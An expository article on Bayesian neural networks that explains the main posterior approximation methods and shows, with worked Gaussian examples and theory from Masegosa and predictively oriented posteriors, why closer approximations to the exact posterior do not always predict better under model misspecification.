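# Why more faithful posterior approximations do not always predict better in Bayesian deep learning

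## Bayesian neural networks and the two ways of judging them

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. An ordinary network predicts with the single setting of the weights that training produces. A Bayesian network averages the outputs of many settings, weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data. When plausible settings give different outputs for an input, the average is less confident, which is the main attraction of the approach. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s.

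Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of any practical size, so researchers approximate it. A closer approximation often predicts no better on new data, and it can predict worse. Methods not designed to approximate the exact Bayesian answer, such as ordinary training repeated a few times, can match or beat it.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that researchers choose before seeing any data. The standard choice, largely for convenience, is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, admits that researchers cannot tell what their priors imply in models this complicated, so they can hardly say whether the priors express their beliefs.

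The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the outcomes in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. For a classifier it is the product, over all training examples, of the probability on the correct label. For regression the usual assumption is that each outcome equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood:

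$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})},\qquad p(\mathcal{D})=\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the prior and the training data. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood or evidence, is a single number that makes the posterior's total probability equal one. To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the network's output over the posterior:

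$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw .$$

This is the posterior predictive, also called the Bayesian model average. Suppose only two settings of the weights are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and they give the label "cat" probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 for some image. The posterior predictive probability of "cat" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

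A real network has thousands to billions of weights, and the integral has as many dimensions. It has no closed formula, because the output depends on the weights through layers of non-linear functions. A grid with ten values per weight needs $10^{20}$ evaluations even for a toy network of twenty weights. Drawing weights at random from the prior also works poorly, since almost every random network fits the training data badly and contributes almost nothing to the average. For any single $w$, one can compute the product $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$, which equals the posterior up to the unknown constant factor $p(\mathcal{D})$. Every practical method works from that product or its gradient. Faster hardware has not made exact inference feasible, and *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats it as intractable for modern networks.

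### How the main methods work

Ordinary training already has a Bayesian reading. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of a loss function on a small random batch of data, moves the weights a step downhill, and repeats. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, spell out the correspondence: with the usual loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the quantity that SGD lowers is

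$$L(w)=-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)-\log p(w),$$

the negative logarithm of the product above under a Gaussian prior. The lowest point of $L$ is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the setting where the posterior density is highest. SGD heads for such a point, usually a local one, and returns nothing about the spread around it.

The Laplace approximation is applied after training. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian with mean $w^*$, the trained weights, and covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $w^*$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so users keep only its diagonal, some of its blocks, or the part for the last layer. Many also replace the network with its linear approximation around $w^*$, because the original network's predictions tend to be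 underconfident when its weights are drawn from the Gaussian.

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, keeps SGD running with a learning rate that makes the weights wander around a solution instead of settling, then fits a Gaussian to the mean and covariance of the weights along the way. This movement is used in place of the curvature that the Laplace approximation computes directly. The Gaussian's width depends on the learning rate, and Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) note in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that users have to set the learning rate schedule by rule of thumb.

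Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member nearest to the posterior. The measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative number that is zero only when two distributions coincide. In mean-field variational inference (MFVI) the family treats all weights as independent, usually as Gaussians that each have their own mean and variance:

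$$q(w)=\prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\,\mu_i,\,s_i^2).$$

The divergence from the posterior involves the unknown $p(\mathcal{D})$, but an identity gets round this:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D})=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\big),$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The left side of the identity does not depend on $q$, so any increase in the ELBO (evidence lower bound) lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO is a measure of how well weights drawn from $q$ fit the data, minus a penalty for the distance of $q$ from the prior. MFVI stores two numbers per weight, which doubles the number of parameters. The divergence it minimizes is large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so when the posterior has several separate peaks, the best $q$ usually concentrates on one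 of them.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior without restricting it to a simple family of distributions. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through weight space so that, in the long run, the time spent in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $L(w)$, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion in many small steps. An accept-or-reject test at the end corrects for the error these steps introduce. After enough repetitions, the weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$ are draws from the exact posterior, and the prediction is the plain average of $p(y\mid x,w_m)$ over them. HMC takes a lot of computation because each small step needs a gradient over the whole training set. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*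 (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports that one sample can take up to tens of thousands of passes through the data. It is also impossible to know for sure that a chain has run long enough.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC is the cheap relative of HMC. Its simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes an SGD step and adds random noise of a prescribed size:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha\nabla\tilde{L}(w_k)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi_k .$$

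Here $\nabla\tilde{L}$ is the gradient estimate from a small batch, $\alpha$ the step size and $\xi_k$ standard Gaussian noise. With exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, the chain would sample from the posterior. In practice, the batch estimate adds more noise and most versions skip the accept-or-reject test, so the samples come from a somewhat different distribution. Later variants add momentum (SGHMC) or cycle the step size so that the chain visits several peaks of the posterior.

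A deep ensemble leaves training alone. One trains the same architecture several times from different random starts and averages the predictions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_i).$$

Many researchers at first described deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, as a non-Bayesian alternative. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that they are better seen as a rough numerical estimate of the posterior predictive. Separate training runs tend to end at different peaks of the posterior, where the networks predict differently, whereas networks sampled around a single peak make largely the same predictions. A weakness of this interpretation is that an ensemble weights every network equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it.

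Any of these methods can also aim at a deliberately altered target. The posterior at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\big(p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is Bayes' rule. The distribution is sharper when $T$ is below 1 and flatter when $T$ is above 1. If one setting of the weights has three times the posterior density of another at $T=1$, the ratio is nine at $T=1/2$ and about 1.7 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates at the MAP estimate, so ordinary training corresponds to the low-temperature limit. SGLD samples at temperature $T$ when its noise term is changed to $\sqrt{2\alpha T}\,\xi_k$. The cold posterior effect is the finding that predictions improve when $T$ is below 1.

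### Fidelity and performance

"A better approximation" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in the field comes from sliding between them.

Weight-space fidelity is how close the approximate posterior is to the exact one as a distribution over weights. The KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance both measure it. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The KL divergence is exactly the gap between $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ and the ELBO, so it can be estimated when a problem is small enough to estimate $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ directly. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the KL divergence this way on data simulated from the network's own prior.

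Predictive fidelity is how close the approximate posterior predictive is to the exact one. It can be high when weight-space fidelity is low, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A layer of 50 units has 50! such arrangements, more than $10^{64}$, and the posterior spreads over all of them. An approximation that covers only one arrangement misses nearly all of the posterior, but its predictions may be unaffected. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) treats a posterior over weights as useful only through the functions it induces. This view fits prediction on a fixed task better than continual learning, where the posterior over weights from one batch of data becomes the prior for the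 next and so has to carry the information forward.

Predictive performance is how well the predictions match held-out data. Unlike either kind of fidelity, it involves the process that generates the data. Deshpande and colleagues picture two surfaces, a lower one of distributions over weights and an upper one of distributions over outcomes. The exact and approximate posteriors lie on the lower surface, and each has its posterior predictive on the upper one. The true distribution of the data is also a point on the upper surface, and a test score measures a predictive distribution's distance from it. A predictive distribution that is closer to the exact posterior predictive is not necessarily closer to the true distribution, because the exact posterior predictive can itself be some way from the truth.

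### The scores

Test log-likelihood is the average log probability that a method gives to the outcomes in a held-out set of $N$ examples:

$$\mathrm{TLL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\mathcal{D}).$$

A higher score is better, and the negative of the score is the log loss. The score averages the predicted probabilities over weights before taking the logarithm. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily: an outcome with predicted probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. On a large test set, the score estimates, up to a constant, the negative KL divergence from the true distribution of outcomes to the predicted one. Because the test set is finite, two methods whose scores differ by less than the sampling error are effectively tied.

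Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability. The comparable measure for regression is root mean squared error.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with success. One sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, meaning the probability on the top class, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

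$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big| .$$

If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but the score means little alone, because a classifier that ignored its input and always reported how common each class is would have an ECE near zero.

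Two further measures compare a method's predictions with those of a reference, in practice a long HMC run, and ignore the true labels. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the method and the reference predict the same top class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap.

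The table below compares a reference prediction with the predictions of two methods, A and B, for an invented input with three classes. The last two columns give each prediction's log-likelihood if the correct class is 1 or 2.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Same top class as reference | Total variation | Log-likelihood, class 1 correct | Log-likelihood, class 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
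| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | | −0.69 | −0.92 |
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | yes | 0.30 | −0.22 | −1.90 |
| Method B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | no | 0.06 | −0.82 | −0.78 |

The total variation is ½ (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30 for A and ½ (0.06 + 0.06 + 0) = 0.06 for B. A picks the same class as the reference but is far too confident in it. B's probabilities hardly differ from the reference's, but the small shift changes the top class. Top-class agreement and total variation therefore rank the two methods in opposite orders. If class 1 is correct, A also has a higher log-likelihood than the reference, even though its total variation is larger than B's.

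### Why test scores stood in for fidelity

For years researchers reported test log-likelihood as evidence that their approximation was closer to the true posterior. Deshpande and colleagues list sixteen papers from 2013 to 2021 that compared approximations this way. The exact posterior was unavailable for comparison, while a test score needs only predictions and held-out data and works for every method, Bayesian or not. The practice also relied on the assumption that Bayes' rule gives the right answer, so a method that predicts better must be nearer to that answer. This inference holds only if the exact posterior predictive is the best predictor available, a condition that can fail under misspecification, when the prior or the likelihood does not describe how the data arise.

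*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) objects that such scores mix errors in the model with errors in inference. A poor score may come from a bad model or from bad inference in a good one, and an inference error can happen to cancel a model error. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had directly tested how well the popular methods match the true posterior with practical networks and datasets.

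Farquhar defends the use of held-out performance because he doubts that "close to the true posterior" has a single meaning. If the posterior has several peaks, the KL divergence in one direction favours fitting a single peak, while in the other direction it favours covering them all. The ranking of methods therefore depends on a choice of direction that nobody has justified. He would judge an approximation by its expected usefulness on a stated problem, with data from the same source. For Bayesian methods, he wants problems that require distinctively Bayesian abilities, such as updating on new data without losing what was learned from the old.

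That is a sound answer for someone who wants good predictions, but it doesn't help decide whether Bayesian inference itself predicts well, because an approximation's score is evidence about that only if the approximation is known to be close to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues suggest ways to check this: models simple enough to have an exact posterior, long MCMC runs where the computing budget allows, and simulation-based calibration, which tests an inference method on data simulated from the model's own prior.

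## Theory: when the exact posterior predicts best, and when it does not

A test score is evidence of fidelity only if closeness to the exact posterior predictive improves predictions. It does when the data come from the stated prior and likelihood. A method's expected log loss then exceeds that of the exact posterior predictive by the expected KL divergence of the method's predictive distribution from the exact one. This result goes back to a 1975 paper by J. Aitchison. Real problems seldom meet these conditions, and a less faithful method can then predict better.

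### The excess-loss identity

Imagine a simulation that produces prediction problems. For each problem it draws weights $w$ from the prior, a training set $\mathcal{D}$ from the likelihood with those weights, and then a test input $X$ with its outcome $Y$. A predictor $r$ is any rule that turns $\mathcal{D}$ and $X$ into a probability distribution for $Y$. It has no access to $w$. Its risk is its expected log loss over all problems:

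$$R(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log r(Y\mid X,\mathcal{D})\big].$$

Write $p$ for the exact posterior predictive. The identity is

$$R(r)-R(p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid X,\mathcal{D})\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid X,\mathcal{D})\big)\Big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The proof is short. Given $\mathcal{D}$, the weights follow the posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$, because the simulation really did draw them from the prior and the data from the likelihood. The test input carries no information about $w$. So, given $X$ and $\mathcal{D}$, the outcome has density $\int p(y\mid X,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$, which is the posterior predictive. For fixed $X$ and $\mathcal{D}$, the expected difference in log loss between $r$ and $p$ is therefore

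$$\sum_y p(y\mid X,\mathcal{D})\,\log\frac{p(y\mid X,\mathcal{D})}{r(y\mid X,\mathcal{D})},$$

and this sum is the KL divergence by definition. Averaging over problems gives the identity. The difference is zero only if $r$ agrees with $p$ on almost every problem.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for networks that learn from simulated datasets to output the posterior predictive directly. Lowering such a network's log loss on the simulated data also moves it towards the exact posterior predictive. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) gives Aitchison's form, which concerns a single dataset. In this form, the posterior predictive is the forecast with the smallest KL divergence from $p(y\mid w)$, averaged over the posterior.

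The three-class example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reference prediction (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) is the exact posterior predictive and the model is correct. Method A, which predicts (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), then has an expected excess loss of 0.23 nats (natural-log units), while Method B, which predicts (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), has 0.008. A has a lower loss than the reference when the true class is class 1, which happens half the time, but its higher loss on the other classes outweighs that gain.

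The same argument works for any proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. The score's own divergence replaces the KL divergence. Lai and colleagues point out that for other divergences the posterior predictive is generally not optimal, even when the model is correct.

### How the link breaks

*Variational Prediction* (2023) describes the posterior predictive as optimal "on average, in the well-specified case". Both qualifications matter.

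Suppose first that the prior or the likelihood is wrong, so that real problems come from some other process. The best possible predictor is then the posterior predictive $p'$ that belongs to that other process. Applying the identity to $r$ and to $p$ and subtracting gives

$$R'(r)-R'(p)=\mathbb{E}'\big[\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,r)\big]-\mathbb{E}'\big[\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\big],$$

where the primes mark averages over the real problems. An approximation beats the exact answer whenever it lies nearer to $p'$. The distance between $r$ and $p$ does not appear in the formula at all.

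Hülskamp and colleagues break the loss down further by comparing a predictor with an oracle that uses the true process of each problem. One part of the shortfall, the context error, remains even for the exact posterior predictive under a correct prior, because a finite dataset leaves the process uncertain. A second part is the predictor's divergence from the exact posterior predictive. The rest depends on how the prior relates to real problems, and it grows when the prior cannot produce those problems or when they are mostly cases the predictor handles badly. Part of it can be negative, when a network generalises beyond the prior that generated its training data.

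Even when the model is correct, the exact posterior can predict worse than an approximation on a benchmark, because the identity averages over problems and a benchmark is usually one problem. Suppose outcomes come from $\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$, a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, where $\theta$ represents the weights and has prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Before any data arrive, the exact posterior predictive is $\mathcal{N}(0,2)$. An alternative prediction, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, treats $\theta$ as certainly zero. Averaged over the prior, the exact prediction is 0.35 nats from the true distribution and the alternative is 0.50 nats from it. The difference of 0.15 is the KL divergence between the two predictions, as the identity requires. If $\theta=0$, however, the alternative matches the true distribution and the exact prediction is 0.10 nats off. If $\theta=2$, the exact prediction is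 better, at 1.10 nats from the true distribution compared with 2.00. Deshpande and colleagues found a case of this kind in a correctly specified linear model with ten observations, where approximations wider than the exact posterior scored better.

Exact Bayesian prediction can also do better whatever the true parameter is. Kuboki notes that, with a vague prior, it often has a lower expected loss than plugging a single estimate into the model. For $\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$ with a flat prior and $n$ observations, the expected divergence from the truth is $\tfrac12\log(1+1/n)$ for the Bayesian prediction and $1/(2n)$ for the plugged-in sample mean. At $n=5$ these are 0.091 and 0.100. The advantage holds for every $\theta$, but it is small and shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

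Researchers who measure fidelity in weights face a different gap. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p_q(y\mid x)\big)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,\|\,q(w)\big),\qquad p_q(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,q(w)\,dw .$$

If the model is correct, a small divergence on the right guarantees a small expected excess loss, but a small excess loss does not imply a small divergence. For example, an approximation that reproduces the exact posterior on only one of the 50! equivalent arrangements of a 50-unit layer gives exact predictions, yet the divergence on the right is infinite. Variational inference minimises the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which in this example is $\log 50!$, or about 148 nats. Even when the swapped divergence is small, the excess log loss can be arbitrarily large,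 because $q$ may give far too little probability to rare outcomes.

Finally, a score may depend on only part of the prediction. Accuracy, for example, depends only on the top class. In the three-class example with a correct model, method A is right 50% of the time on that input and method B only 40%, although B is far closer to the exact probabilities. Root mean squared error depends only on the predicted mean, so it is the same for a forecast with the right spread and a much too narrow one with the same mean.

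Deshpande and colleagues distinguish three distances: from the approximate predictive distribution to the truth, which test log-likelihood estimates up to a constant; from the approximate predictive distribution to the exact posterior predictive; and from the approximate posterior to the exact posterior over the parameters. The first two nearly coincide when the exact posterior predictive is close to the truth, as it usually is with a correct model and plenty of data. Deshpande and colleagues argue that essentially every real analysis is misspecified, and that someone with no uncertainty left about the parameters has little reason to use Bayesian inference. That is fair for simple models, but a large network can still have many undetermined weights after a great deal of data, so the gap between its exact posterior predictive and the truth has to be measured.

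### A Gaussian model with the wrong variance

We can calculate the effect of misspecification exactly in an example with one parameter. Lai and colleagues and *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, discussed below, both use versions of it. The model is again $\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$, now with a flat prior on $\theta$, but the data come from $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$. The model can therefore match the true mean but not the true variance.

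After $n$ observations with mean $\bar y$, the exact posterior is $\mathcal{N}(\bar y,1/n)$. With $n=100$ and $\bar y$ near zero it is $\mathcal{N}(0,0.01)$. Predicting a new outcome adds the model's own variance of 1, so the posterior predictive is $\mathcal{N}(0,1.01)$. For two Gaussians with mean zero, the KL divergence from a true variance $a$ to a predicted variance $b$ is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{a}{b}-1-\log\frac{a}{b}\Big).$$

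With $a=4$ and $b=1.01$ this comes to $\tfrac12(3.96-1-1.38)=0.79$ nats. The 95% interval of the exact prediction, roughly from −1.97 to 1.97, contains only about two thirds of new outcomes. More data do not help, because as $n$ grows the predictive tends to $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, which is 0.81 nats from the true distribution.

If we replace the posterior with $\theta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,3)$, the approximation is very poor, because its standard deviation is 17 times too large. But averaging $\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$ over it gives variance $3+1=4$, so the prediction matches the true distribution exactly. The table shows what happens as the Gaussian widens.

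| Distribution over θ | Wasserstein distance from the exact posterior | Averaged prediction | Average log loss of the single models | Log loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.01), exact | 0 | N(0, 1.01) | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| N(0, 1) | 0.90 | N(0, 2) | 3.42 | 2.27 |
| N(0, 3) | 1.63 | N(0, 4) | 4.42 | 2.11 |
| N(0, 8) | 2.73 | N(0, 9) | 6.92 | 2.24 |

Moving away from the exact posterior improves the prediction until the variance reaches 3. Beyond that, the prediction becomes too wide and the loss rises again. The improvement comes from errors that happen to offset the missing variance, not from lower fidelity in itself.

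*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a self-confidence ratio to detect this failure. The ratio is the actual expected squared error of a method's predictions divided by the error that the method's own distribution implies. A reliable method has a ratio of 1. In the Gaussian example the ratio is about 4/1.01, or nearly 4.

### Why the posterior settles on one model

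The posterior density at a parameter value is a product over the whole dataset, so it depends on how well that value alone fits all the data. In the Gaussian example, $\theta=1$ gives a higher density than $\theta=0$ to the roughly 40% of outcomes above 0.5 and a lower density to the rest. After 100 observations with mean zero, the posterior density at $\theta=1$ is only $e^{-50}$ times that at $\theta=0$, because the model class cannot use different parameter values for different outcomes.

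An equivalent definition of the posterior shows the same thing in general. For independent observations $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the exact posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid w)\Big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}{n}.$$

The prior's term fades as $n$ grows. What remains is the average loss of the single models in $q$, and an average is lowest when all the probability sits on the best one. But the prediction is an average of probabilities, taken before the logarithm, and its loss obeys a different relation:

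$$\text{average loss of the members}=\text{loss of the averaged prediction}+\text{averaging gain}.$$

The averaging gain is never negative and is zero only if the members agree. Since the left side is the sum of the two terms on the right, minimising it also tends to reduce the gain, and with it the disagreement that makes averaging worthwhile. In the table, the single models at variance 3 have an average loss of 4.42, against 2.92 under the exact posterior, but their averaged prediction has a loss of 2.11, against 2.90.

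The exact posterior's weakness in large samples concerns wrong models for which some average over the members predicts better than every single member. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* calls this non-trivial misspecification. When no average beats the best single member, it calls the misspecification trivial. For example, suppose the model is $\mathcal{N}(\theta,4)$ and the truth is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Every member's prediction is already too wide, and averaging over $\theta$ can only widen it, so no average improves on the best single member.

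### Masegosa's analysis

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, turned the argument into a theory of learning from finite data. He used PAC-Bayes bounds, which cap the loss on new data in terms of the training loss. Such a bound holds with a chosen probability over random training sets, and for every distribution $q$ at once. With $\ell(w)$ for the expected log loss of a single setting on new data and $\hat\ell(w)$ for its average training loss, the bound he started from has the form

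$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(w)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_q[\hat\ell(w)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))+C}{n},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $q$. The exact posterior minimises the right-hand side. To that extent Bayesian inference is an optimal learning rule, but the bound concerns the average loss of the members. Masegosa proved that a distribution minimising this average also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction if and only if no average beats the best single model.

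His remedy is a tighter inequality with a term for disagreement:

$$\text{loss of the averaged prediction}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(w)]-V(q),\qquad V(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[(p(y\mid w)-p_q(y))^2\big]}{2\max_w p(y\mid w)^2}\right].$$

The variance $V(q)$ is zero when all members give the same predictions. The distribution that minimises this second bound never predicts worse than the best single model, and predicts equally well if the model is correct. In practice one minimises the training version, $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\ell(w)]-\hat V(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))/n$, which is the objective of ordinary variational inference minus $\hat V$, the variance computed on the training data.

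Masegosa tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with 20 hidden units to classify images and to predict the lower half of an image from the upper half. The variance term lowered the test log loss compared with MFVI, and a version with a tighter bound lowered it further. The exception was CIFAR-10 classification, where no variational method beat a single MAP network. He also trained ensembles whose members all began from the same weights and saw the same batches, so that only the variance term could make them differ. These ensembles did better than the variational methods.

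He offers this as a reason why Bayesian neural networks often fail to beat standard training. That explanation is less secure than the theorems. The posterior collapses onto one model in the large-sample limit, and a network with more weights than training examples can be far from that limit. A classifier's likelihood also allows any set of class probabilities, so a large enough single network can often imitate the average of several, whereas no single model in the Gaussian example has variance 4. The theory therefore shows that exact inference can predict worse than other methods, but it doesn't establish how much of the shortfall in real networks comes from this cause.

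### Predictively oriented posteriors

Masegosa's bound approximates the quantity of interest. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, optimise it directly. With the log score, their posterior is the distribution that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p(y_i\mid w)\,q(w)\,dw+\frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}{n}.$$

The new objective differs from the one that defines the Bayesian posterior only in taking the logarithm after averaging. *PAC$^m$-Bayes* (2020) proposes an objective between the two, which averages $m$ draws inside the logarithm. With $m=1$ and the standard weight on the prior, it gives the Bayesian posterior. In the Gaussian example, the distribution that optimizes the new objective converges to $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$. The resulting distribution weights each parameter value to reflect the share of the data it describes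 best.

The main theorem compares these posteriors with Gibbs posteriors, a family that includes the Bayesian one and scores each parameter value separately. The authors also let users replace the log score with another proper score and reweight data against prior, and the theorem covers that general form. For a large enough dataset:

- if the model is correct, the expected predictive divergences of the two methods differ by at most order $\log n/\sqrt n$, under the usual conditions;
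- if the misspecification is non-trivial, the predictively oriented posterior is strictly better, and its predictions approach those of the best average;
- if some average of the models equals the truth, its predictions converge to the truth, while the Gibbs posterior still collapses onto one model.

These guarantees assume independent data and, for the log score, further technical restrictions. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, using a regression model with 21 coefficients, the Bayesian prediction intervals were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%. The predictively oriented posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss. McLatchie and colleagues computed it with a set of interacting samples, and they acknowledge that simple versions of the algorithm are infeasible in high dimensions. Lai and colleagues reduce the computation by searching a restricted family of distributions,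 but this introduces an error that more data may not remove.

An October 2026 follow-up removes part of the difficulty. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, replace $q$ with $m$ parameter settings, or particles, which they sample jointly. For the log score the joint density is

$$\pi(w_1,\dots,w_m\mid\mathcal{D})\ \propto\ \prod_{i=1}^n\Big\{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(y_i\mid w_j)\Big\}^{\alpha}\prod_{j=1}^m p(w_j),$$

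where $\alpha$ sets the weight on the data. Unlike the original posterior, this is a formula that a computer can evaluate, so standard samplers such as HMC apply. The authors prove that the KL divergence between the distribution of a single particle and the exact predictively oriented posterior falls in proportion to $1/m$ for a fixed dataset. On crime counts for 85 regions of France in the 1830s, 16 particles were enough for significantly better predictions of held-out regions than the Bayesian posterior gave. With 256 particles, HMC took about four hours, and a sampler built for this density took about two minutes. The model in that test had nine parameters, a long way from a neural network.

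### What the change costs, and the case for a better model

A distribution tuned for prediction no longer represents a belief about the parameters. In the Gaussian example, $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$ is as wide after a million observations as after a hundred, although after a million the sample mean locates the true mean to within about 0.002. A scientist who read its width as uncertainty about the mean would greatly overestimate that uncertainty. The exact posterior understates the uncertainty, but the error is smaller. After 100 observations its standard deviation is 0.1, while the sample mean's is 0.2.

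Updating is also harder. McLatchie and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that there is generally no simple rule for computing the new distribution from the old one and a new observation. The old distribution therefore cannot serve as the prior for the next update. Joint predictions also need care. If two future outcomes are predicted from one shared draw of $\theta$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$, the predictions have a correlation of 0.75, whereas the true outcomes are independent. The predictive distribution is correct for each outcome separately, but it is correct for pairs only if each outcome gets its own draw.

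McLatchie and colleagues answer that uncertainty should not keep shrinking when no parameter value explains the data. They cite the Hubble tension, a conflict between measurements of the universe's expansion and the standard cosmological model, as a case where more of the same data should not make scientists surer of the model's parameters. This is a reasonable requirement for reported uncertainty, but it concerns trust in the model, and a posterior over parameters assumes the model is correct.

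A defender of Bayesian inference can therefore blame the model. If the variance in the Gaussian example is also inferred, the model becomes $\mathcal{N}(\theta,\sigma^2)$, and the exact posterior concentrates near $\theta=0$ and $\sigma^2=4$. After 100 observations its prediction is typically about 0.01 nats from the truth, compared with 0.79 when the variance was fixed. Another fix is to give every observation its own mean, $y_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\theta_i,1)$, and infer how the means vary across the population. The data then support $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$ as the distribution of the means, even though it was wrong as a belief about a single fixed $\theta$.

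Lai and colleagues interpret their own method as an implicit expansion of the model. The particle density above supports this interpretation, since at $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior of a model that mixes $m$ components equally. McLatchie and colleagues nevertheless distinguish the two approaches, because a full mixture model needs priors on the number of components and their weights, and its parameters lose the simple meaning they had in the original model.

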